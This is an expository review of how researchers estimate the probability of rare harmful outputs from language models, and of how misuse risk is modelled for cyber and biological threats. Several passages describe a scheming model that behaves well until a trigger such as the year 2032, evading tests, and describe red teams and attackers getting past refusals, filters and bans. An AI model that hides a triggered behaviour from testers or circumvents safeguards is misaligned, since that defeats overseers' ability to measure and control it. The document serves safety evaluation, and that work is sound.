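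Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model still fails after fine-tuning has made the failure rarer. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then reverse the change and exaggerate the reversal until the failure is common. They take about 1,000 samples at a single strength of this reversal and use the token probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the reversal is reduced to zero. They tested the method on security flaws in code written by Qwen3-8B, such as comparing two passwords in a way that leaks information through timing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000.

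The problem with answer B also occurred in their experiments. When a flaw took only one form, importance sampling was usually the more accurate method. But for one longer task with a true rate of 1.2 in 10,000, none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the amplified failures, and the importance sampling estimate was more than 60 times too low. For another task, it was 11 times too high. Extrapolation came within about 30% of the true rate on both tasks, but was eight times too low on a third. Reichherzer and colleagues could explain the errors only because they had direct counts to compare with, which an auditor would not have.

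| Method | What testers need | How far researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights; examples of harmful and harmless prompts | About 1 in 10,000, on five open models |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest queries (Jones and colleagues) | A probability for each test query; future queries that resemble the test queries | From 100–1,000 queries to 90,000, on Claude models |
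| Subset simulation (Wang and colleagues) | Labelled examples of failures; a classifier that separates them | Groups with at least 1 attacker per 1,000 users |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Access to the model's internal states; a harm score for unfinished answers | 1 in 80,000 on a tiny model, 1 in 400 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights; a smooth score for the event | 1 in a billion, for easily verified events on two small models |
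| Blending with an unsafe copy (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version of the model | 1 in 100,000, for ranking only, on Qwen 3 4B |
| Amplified fine-tuning (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Versions from before and after fine-tuning | A few in 100,000, for code flaws in Qwen3-8B |

Except for those on Yang and colleagues' artificial events, all of these tests stop roughly where direct sampling would take too much compute. A developer would want to use the methods for rarer events, where nobody can check the estimates directly. Butler and Finelli had the same difficulty with voting programs, because they could test independence only in programs that failed fairly often. The limit of $2.7 \times 10^{-19}$ per query in the first section is almost four billion times lower than the probability of the rarest event in the table.

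Most of the methods also require the model's weights or full token probabilities, so an outside evaluator who can only send queries can't use them. Developers have access to both, but the published tests of individual probabilities mostly used models far smaller than the ones developers now sell.

### When the grader is wrong

A person can't read millions of answers, so another model usually decides which ones are harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is $t$, the grader catches a fraction $d$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then the measured rate is

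$$d\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in a million, and the grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. In a million answers, it flags about 101, of which one is harmful, so the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate. If the model stopped giving harmful answers entirely, the measured rate would fall by only 1%.

If the grader instead has no false alarms but misses nine harmful answers in ten, the measured rate is 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate. A grader can make both errors, and they need not cancel. With this miss rate and the earlier false-alarm rate, the grader flags about 100 answers in a million and probably misses the one harmful answer.

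In principle, the developer can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$t = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{d - f}.$$

But for very rare failures, this correction requires an extremely accurate value of $f$. In the example with no missed failures, the measured rate is 1.01 in 10,000. If the developer's estimate of $f$ is 10% too low, the corrected rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the true rate. If the estimate is 10% too high, the corrected rate is negative.

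People can remove the grader's false alarms by reading the 101 answers it flagged, which takes an afternoon. Missed failures are much harder to find because they are among the million answers that the grader passed. By the rule of three, someone would have to read 3 million such answers and find nothing harmful to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in a million are harmful.

Wang and colleagues correct for both errors by multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful) and dividing by its recall (the share of harmful answers that it flags). The correction is exact if both values come from the same mix of answers as the measurement. In the first example, the precision is about 1%, so the correction gives the true rate of 1 in a million. But if the developer measured precision on a test set in which half the answers were harmful,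 the precision would be 99.99%, and the corrected rate would still be 100 times too high.

False alarms also affect the finding that models eventually give harmful answers to most requests. If a grader wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000, a model that always refuses would appear to have given at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. Angell and colleagues' grader was probably more accurate. It flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so if its false-alarm rate is the same for every request, that rate is at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model's answers. The grader may be less reliable on models that refuse in a different style.

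Importance sampling can hide the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example with 500 samples, each refusal has a weight of 2.5. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal, the estimate rises by $2.5/500 = 0.005$, which is 50 times the true rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens in only 2% of tests. The other 98% look fine, but the average estimate over all tests is still twice the true rate.

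Even a perfectly consistent grader may measure the wrong thing. Jones and colleagues used the keyword "bleach" for chlorine gas, but that word also appears in a warning not to mix household cleaners. Reichherzer and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by using a program to check code for specific flaws, but most harmful answers can't be checked this way.

### From harmful outputs to a deployed system

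The estimates apply to queries that arrive at random, but attackers keep trying. If a question gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, an attacker who asks it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the question would usually be faster, because an innocent paraphrase can change the odds a lot. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't learn from the model's replies.

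Wang and colleagues include attackers as a fraction $\eta$ of all users. If a conversation turn succeeds with probability $a$ for attackers and $b$ for everyone else, the overall rate is

$$\eta\,a + (1-\eta)\,b.$$

If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker and attacks succeed 10% of the time, attackers alone produce 1 harmful answer in 10,000. If a new jailbreak spreads online and ten times as many people attack the model, that rate rises tenfold, although the model hasn't changed. A developer can't learn $\eta$, the share of users who are attackers, by testing the model.

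Ordinary users also change over time, but Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They suggest using past conversations or a small trial release to make this roughly true. Like the failure-free tests in the previous section, this approach doesn't account for new uses or a model that can detect tests. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a failure that occurs only with one exact trigger phrase.

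Importance sampling is also harder for long agent runs, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, and Yang and colleagues warn that small differences accumulate. If each token's ratio varies independently by about 1%, the weights vary by about 10% over 100 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce, they typically vary by a factor of more than 20, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations, but it requires a second model to simulate the user, and they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before responding.

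Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different method that might suit longer texts. They repeatedly cut off a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and tend to keep endings that are closer to the rare outcome. So far, they have applied the method to unusually hard-to-read children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found none.

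Finally, a rate of harmful answers counts every harmful answer equally, however severe the harm. The StrongREJECT requests cover fake passports and insults as well as more dangerous subjects, so the overall rate could halve while the rate for weapons doubled. Even for a single subject, converting the rate into a probability of attack requires the separate estimate described in the first section. That estimate depends partly on whether a thousand harmful answers go to a thousand different people or to one attacker who needed them all.

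## Failures that no test has shown: estimates from a network's internal workings

Most of the methods in the previous section produce the failure somewhere, for instance in a copy of the model that no longer refuses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) deals with the harder case where a model may misbehave only on inputs that nobody can find, so testers have to estimate the probability of failure without an example of it.

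### An engineering assistant with no known failure

The center's example is an AI engineering assistant that reads a description of a project and suggests what to do. It must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The developer has a detector, a second program that judges whether a suggestion is catastrophic, but running it on every suggestion after release would cost too much. The developer wants to know

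$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

where $x$ is a project description drawn from a distribution $D$, $M(x)$ is the assistant's suggestion, and $C$ is 1 if the detector judges it catastrophic. The assistant always gives the same answer to the same description, so chance enters only through which descriptions arrive.

The usual remedy is adversarial training. A red team (people or programs that attack the assistant) looks for inputs that lead to catastrophic suggestions, and the developer trains the assistant until those inputs no longer do. This fixes only the failures the team finds. Suppose one in a trillion of the descriptions the team might write would trigger a catastrophic suggestion. A team that tries a million of them has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. If users then send a billion similar descriptions a day, the assistant will make a catastrophic suggestion about once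 every three years on average. Users may also send descriptions unlike any the team would write, and attackers may search harder than the team did.

A scheming assistant that could recognise tests would be even harder to catch. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The center hopes that such a model would occasionally slip. If it mistook one test in 10 million for the real thing, a million tests would have only about a 10% chance of catching it, but a method that could estimate that probability directly would expose it. An honest assistant would almost never produce a working doomsday device by accident, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still be enough to distinguish the two.

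### Extending a curve beyond the data

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation extrapolation, testers run the model on ordinary inputs, record the activations and fit a probability distribution to them. They then work out which activations would produce the failure and calculate how much probability the distribution assigns to them. This gives an estimate even if none of the recorded activations would produce the failure.

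Suppose, for example, that the assistant makes a catastrophic suggestion whenever one internal number, a "danger score", exceeds 6. On 10,000 ordinary descriptions, the score averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1, and never gets close to 6. If the testers fit a bell curve to these scores, they get a probability of about one in a billion that a score exceeds 6. They could also fit a Student-t curve, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, meaning it falls off more slowly at the ends. The fewer "degrees of freedom" it has, the heavier its tails. All the curves below have the same average and standard deviation.

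| Curve | Scores above 4 expected in 10,000 inputs | Probability of a score above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.3 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Student-t, 100 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | 1 in 83 million |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | 1.3 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 | 1 in 38,000 |

With 10,000 scores, careful testers could tell the bottom two curves from a bell curve, but they would struggle to tell the top two apart, even though those already differ by a factor of 12.

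The scores may not follow any of these curves. If one input in a million sends the score to 8, the scores for the other inputs can still form a perfect bell curve. The testers would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual in 10,000 inputs, and their estimate of one in a billion would be 1,000 times too low. A model that waits for 2032 could well behave like this.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations per layer, and a failure may require several of them to be extreme at once. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags a suggestion only when it is extreme in 20 respects. If each is extreme for one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are extreme at once is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Like the calculation for the two reactor pumps, this one depends on the assumption of independence. If one project in a million is of an unusual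 kind that makes all 20 extreme together, the probability is at least $10^{-6}$.

The center would prefer to calculate the activations instead of sampling them. In the simplest version of this method, the testers model the inputs as a bell curve in many dimensions, calculate the averages and correlations that the next layer would produce, fit a new bell curve to those, and repeat this until they reach the detector's output. The center considers this framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons.

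Each step of the estimate loses information about how the network computed a number. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the results agree. They always will, but testers who can't follow the computation will treat the results as two independent coin flips and put the probability of agreement at 50%.

The other flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the testers' distribution includes such combinations, they will predict that a network that checks its own work will fail checks it never actually fails. If the distribution excludes all such combinations, the testers' estimate can be above zero only if the distribution contains a real failing input, and their original problem was finding one.

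### Wu and Hilton's test on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), by two of the center's researchers, compared extrapolation with importance sampling. It used three transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish word fragments, and capital letters following "She screamed:". Each method estimated the probability that the model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next.

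For each model and kind of text, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so with ordinary sampling the model would usually never output the chosen token.

Two of the methods applied importance sampling to the inputs instead of the answers. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favoured the target, so it could find combinations of tokens that work together.

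The other two methods extrapolated from activations. The simpler one, which was similar to the danger-score example, fitted a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token. The other split each recorded activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target token gets the highest score only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one input out of 10,000. The recorded inputs would contain six or seven cases of each but almost certainly none of both. Among the artificial activations, about one in 100 million would have both, which is the correct probability if the two parts are independent.

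Both importance sampling methods did better than recombination, which did better than the bell-shaped curve. The curve was barely better than giving the same optimal guess for every token. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, called this a negative but not conclusive result for the center's approach.

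Wu and Hilton still see a reason to continue, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that nobody knows how to trace back to the input. Searching for an input that produces one particular hash is hopeless, but treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of $2^{-256}$.

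### How to score an estimate of zero

The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, their penalty is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often gives zero because it finds no input that makes the model produce the token. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted to the true probabilities. They fitted the formula for each token using only the other tokens, which made the comparison between methods fair. But an auditor could not make the same adjustment without already knowing the true probabilities of similar failures.

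Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make this objection and propose a penalty that needs no adjustment:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much larger the penalty is for underestimating than for overestimating. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives Wu and Hilton's penalty. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty for a tenfold error is about 3 in either direction. With the value of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu use alongside $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty for estimating zero when the true probability is 1 in 10 million is about 330. Both penalties are "proper" scoring rules, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

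Parulekar and Liu also explain why recombination gave distorted estimates. The method makes the two parts of an activation uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at the extremes. The method's estimates were mostly too high, and more so for the rarest tokens.

Their own method resembles subset simulation from the previous section but works on activations. It fits a heavy-tailed Student-t curve to each coordinate of the recorded activations, then draws a large set of artificial activations from these curves. It discards those furthest from making the target token win, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them return to the discarded range. It repeats these steps until the target token wins, and the estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. As in the danger-score example, the choice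 of curve mattered a lot. In tuning runs, the penalty with bell curves was typically five times the penalty with Student-t curves.

On the same benchmark with $\alpha = 1.5$, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, recombination beat it, because overestimates are then penalized less. A regulator who mainly fears underestimates might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate. Recombination's errors were on the cautious side for these tokens and small models, but nobody knows whether they would be for another model.

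Errors for individual tokens were also large, typically spreading over a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten), depending on the method and setting. Some of the spread comes from the reference values, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appeared only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, but Parulekar and Liu calculate that this explains little of it. They add that the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. They present their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as a certificate of safety.

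### Calculating from the weights alone

The center has since found a method that needs no samples and is more efficient than sampling, but it is for a much simpler kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the activations by their cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the averages and covariances, which define a bell curve, and the higher orders measure departures from it. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses the network's weights to calculate those of each following layer. By tracking higher orders, it can correct for some of these departures.

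In one test, Wu and colleagues used a new method to estimate the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. They allowed the method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For events rarer than 1 in 5,695, sampling with that much computation does worse than always guessing zero. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000, and it remained better than the alternatives down to roughly 1 in 50 million.

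However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were random numbers from a bell curve. Training adds structure to a network that the method doesn't take into account, and Wu and colleagues expect that testers would need a record of training to find it. This structure might even be hidden in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from the code than from running it, and the same could be done to a network's weights.

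The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it appears. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the center's researchers admits that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this. He writes that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Even with a full record of training, no method is likely to work for every network, because estimating such probabilities accurately is at least as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The center hopes to estimate them well enough to detect a model that causes harm deliberately. It argues that any information the model uses to decide when to act must be somewhere in its weights or its training.

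### A guaranteed minimum

All of these estimates can be wrong by an unknown amount, so a proven bound would be very valuable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves only a lower bound, which guarantees that a model's probability of giving a harmful answer is at least a certain amount.

The method treats all the answers a model could give to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. This sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because any harmful answers they missed would only add to it. To decide where to search, they compare the network's activations with a direction typical of harmful answers.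 If this guidance is poor, they find fewer harmful answers and the bound is weaker but still valid.

The guarantee covers a single prompt, one model with particular sampling settings, answers up to a set length (128 tokens in the experiments), and the testers' definition of harm. Nazeri and colleagues tested Phi-4 and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For two prompts about making an explosive, they counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids, so a warning could count as harmful, as with "bleach" in the previous section.

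They compared their bounds with ordinary 95% confidence limits from sampling, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens for each method. These are the results at one of the standard settings:

| | Proven lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 in 2.4 million | 5.2% |
| Phi-4 | 1 in 44 trillion | 26.4% |

The upper limits are so high because 1,000 tokens are enough for a few dozen answers at most. A tester who sees no failures in 12 answers gets a limit of 26.4%. More answers would lower it, but only slowly.

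Nazeri and colleagues describe their framework as safety certification, but a safety case needs an upper bound, and theirs comes from ordinary sampling. A lower bound above the developer's limit can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but one below the limit doesn't prove that the model is safe. In principle, testers could get a proven upper bound from the same tree by subtracting the total probability of the harmless answers they find from 1. To show that harm is rarer than one in a million, they would have to find harmless answers with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%, and there are too many possible answers to do this for any but the shortest replies.

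### From one token to a catastrophe

Researchers have tested activation extrapolation on transformers with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu say nobody has checked whether their results hold for modern-sized models. Larger models may well be harder. Even among the three small models tested, the importance sampling method that adjusted each input token separately did worse than the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to more complicated interactions between tokens.

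The failures in these experiments were also unusually easy to define. Only a simple calculation separates the last layer's activations from the choice of the next token, so testers know exactly which activations lead to the failure. A developer who feared one particular token could block it. A dangerous plan, however, may take thousands of tokens and can be worded in countless ways. Wu and Hilton suggest that testers could define such failures with another model, for example by counting code as buggy if GPT-4 labels it as buggy. Testers would then have to trace the probability through both models.

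To detect catastrophes, the Alignment Research Center proposes using a weaker but trusted model, which would have extra time and could question the stronger one. If the weaker model can never recognise some catastrophic plans, and the stronger model knows which ones, even a perfect estimate of the probability of an alarm would leave those plans out. False alarms could also far outnumber true ones if catastrophes are rare, as with the graders in the previous section.

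Testers also need to know the distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew every input token independently, which is not how people write. A network's weights don't show how often users will ask for help with homework, so developers would have to measure this in real conversations. Today's conversations are the wrong distribution for a model that misbehaves only from 2032 onward, because a correct estimate of how often it misbehaves in them could be close to zero.

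Wu and Hilton propose using an artificial distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. Suppose a model fails only on inputs that convince it the year is 2032, and these make up one in $10^{15}$ of the distribution. A perfect method would then estimate the probability of failure at $10^{-15}$, although in 2032 every input might trigger a failure. A developer could treat this estimate as a sign of scheming if an honest model would score far lower, but it would not be the probability of a catastrophe in any actual year. A model could also wait for something that testers can't write down in advance, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. That input would be so improbable under any distribution the testers could construct that the estimate might be too small to serve even as a warning.

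## Cyber and biological misuse: risk models built from tests and expert judgement

A developer can turn a model's rate of dangerous answers into a probability of attack by building a misuse risk model, which estimates several factors separately and multiplies them. The usual factors are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The modeller estimates each factor with and without AI. The difference, called uplift, is how much the AI system raises an attacker's chance of success or the harm done.

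### From attackers to losses

Suppose that criminal groups defraud companies with false invoices. An employee has to open a fake email, the group has to read the company's mail without anyone noticing, and the company has to pay the invoice. Without AI, these steps succeed 20%, 50% and 20% of the time, each given that the previous one succeeded, so 2% of attempts succeed. A language model writes more convincing emails, which raises the first figure to 30% and the total to 3%. It also brings in more groups and lets each one work faster.

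| Factor | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI | Uncertainty of the product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 75 to 300 | Factor of 2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 40 to 160 | Factor of 2.7 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1% to 9% | Factor of 4.4 |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 to $400,000 | Factor of 7.6 |

The yearly loss is $10 million without AI and $36 million with it. The last column assumes that each factor follows a log-normal distribution and that errors in different factors are independent. Some errors then cancel, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of

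$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 3)^2+(\ln 4)^2}\approx 7.6$$

in either direction. The 90% range for the loss with AI therefore runs from about $4.8 million to $270 million. If the errors all go the same way, perhaps because the modeller overrates AI at every step, the factor is $2\times2\times3\times4=48$, and the range runs from $750,000 to $1.7 billion.

As with the reactor estimates, a wide distribution has an average well above its median. If the errors are independent, the average loss is about $77 million, roughly twice the central estimate.

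Much of this uncertainty comes from the loss per success, which AI doesn't change in this example. If each fraud really costs $400,000, both totals are four times higher, but AI still multiplies the loss by 3.6. A modeller can therefore know the uplift fairly well while knowing very little about the harm, but needs both to compare the risk with a limit stated in dollars or deaths.

### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

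The most detailed public models of this kind come from SaferAI, a research organisation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Ziosi and colleagues do, against judging risk by capability alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

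Sorting attacks by attacker, target and technique can produce 560 combinations, of which the cyber team kept nine. These range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a leading state's cyber unit stealing missile designs. The rest cover data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload websites, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. The team measured all harm in dollars.

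The estimates without AI already required a lot of guessing. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed the number of gangs of about ten people that attack small companies through flaws in their web software and both steal and lock the data. They started with about 700 gangs that rent ransomware from larger groups, a number based on assumptions about the size of eight such groups. They assumed that a third of the gangs, or roughly 200, had about ten people, and that 40% of those, or 80, attacked small companies. They then multiplied the 80 by 40% for the share that both steal and lock data, and by 29% for the share that get in through software flaws, which gave about 10.

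The 90% range for the number of gangs runs from 1 to 40. The second 40% came from a single report. Other cited reports found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those gangs may not have locked anything. Using 90% instead of 40% would give an estimate of 21 gangs. Each gang makes an estimated 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

For the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The models include the tactics that an attack needs and treat the attack as a failure if any of them fails. If $s_i$ is success at tactic $i$ and $B$ is the AI's score on a test, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

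$$\prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B).$$

### Turning a test score into a probability

Nobody has data on how an AI's test score relates to a gang's chance of breaking into a company, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate this. It used two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Its tasks had no reliable difficulty ranking, so SaferAI had a language model rank them and a human expert check part of the ranking.

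The experts then imagined an AI that could reliably solve a particular task but nothing harder, and estimated how likely a gang with full access to it would be to succeed at a given step. They repeated this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produced a curve that converts a test score into a probability. They did the same for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage. Murray and colleagues encouraged the experts to consider what else such an AI could probably do, because the test tasks differ from robbing a company.

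This is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their numbers privately. Each scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, which meant about 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five kinds of security specialist and give estimates, which one human expert reviewed.

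Some of the human answers were odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same number for every task, however difficult. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, though even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group was right.

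In another check, SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the altered probabilities were for attacks without AI, which the reviewer had experience with. The result is weaker evidence that experts would notice a bad estimate of how much a future AI will help an attacker.

### Simulated losses

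To combine the answers, SaferAI fitted a distribution to each expert's range for each factor. It then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Drawing all the values from one expert matters because someone who expects AI to help with one step probably expects it to help with others. Mixing experts within a draw would have partly cancelled out the differences between experts and made the range of results too narrow.

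The team ran the models for AI at the level of October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test tasks. The best scores the team used for October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The October 2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical AI generally raised it further. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

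In the scenario with human estimates, the average simulated loss was higher than at least three quarters of the draws because a minority of very high losses pulled it up. The human experts expected much larger uplift than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of uplift for comparison.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the loss were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated reasons were that current AI tools would slow these attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculated the average as

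$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. Suppose the number of gangs without AI is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40. The average is 13.5. If the language model then answers that AI raises the number to 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the average is 11. The best guess has gone up by 10%, and the average has gone down by 19%, merely because the second range is narrower and more symmetric.

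Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it, both of which tend to make the estimates too high. Other choices tend to make them too low, such as asking experts to estimate averages, because people find it hard to include very rare, very expensive attacks in an average. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling such attacks separately.

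### Asking about the damage directly

In the online discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter doubted that multiplying factors together was better than asking experts directly how much damage they expect, because the factors affect each other. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences. SaferAI's models leave out both effects, since they treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated. In the invoice example, if AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, the profit from each attempt rises by half, so the estimate of 150 groups may be too low.

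*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports expert estimates of the damage from worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The experts' median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to create such worms was widely available. Under the same assumption, their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and the study describes all its estimates as highly uncertain.

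An expert who answers a direct question can allow for criminals and defenders responding to each other, but nobody can see whether the expert did so. If one expert says "triple" and another says "no change", we can't tell from those answers alone whether they disagree about the worms or about the companies' defences. SaferAI's method shows where they disagree, but it leaves out some of the interactions between criminals and defenders. Asking both kinds of question would be sensible, since a large gap between the answers would show that the multiplication had left something out or that the experts had overlooked something.

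### Red-team hours and the remaining risk

SaferAI's models describe attackers who have got past an AI's safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to calculate how much risk remains when the safeguards are working. In their example, an imaginary developer offers an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice works alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans suspicious users.

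Experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. The developer then pays a red team to get the answers despite the safeguards, and records how many hours each member needs. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because bans would interrupt this work. Instead, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results for each ban that would have happened.

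The next step is to work out how many people would persist for that long. Let $a$ be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the harm from a successful attempt, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time $t$ that people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after that time. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ with the protected assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. In the formula, safeguards delay the attacker. If evading them takes extra time $E$, an attacker needs time $t+E$ to have the same chance of success as an attacker with an unprotected assistant would have after time $t$.

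In an invented example with ten attempts a year, evading the safeguards takes two months for every month of useful work with the assistant, so someone who spends three months gets only one month of help.

| Time spent on the attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
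| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
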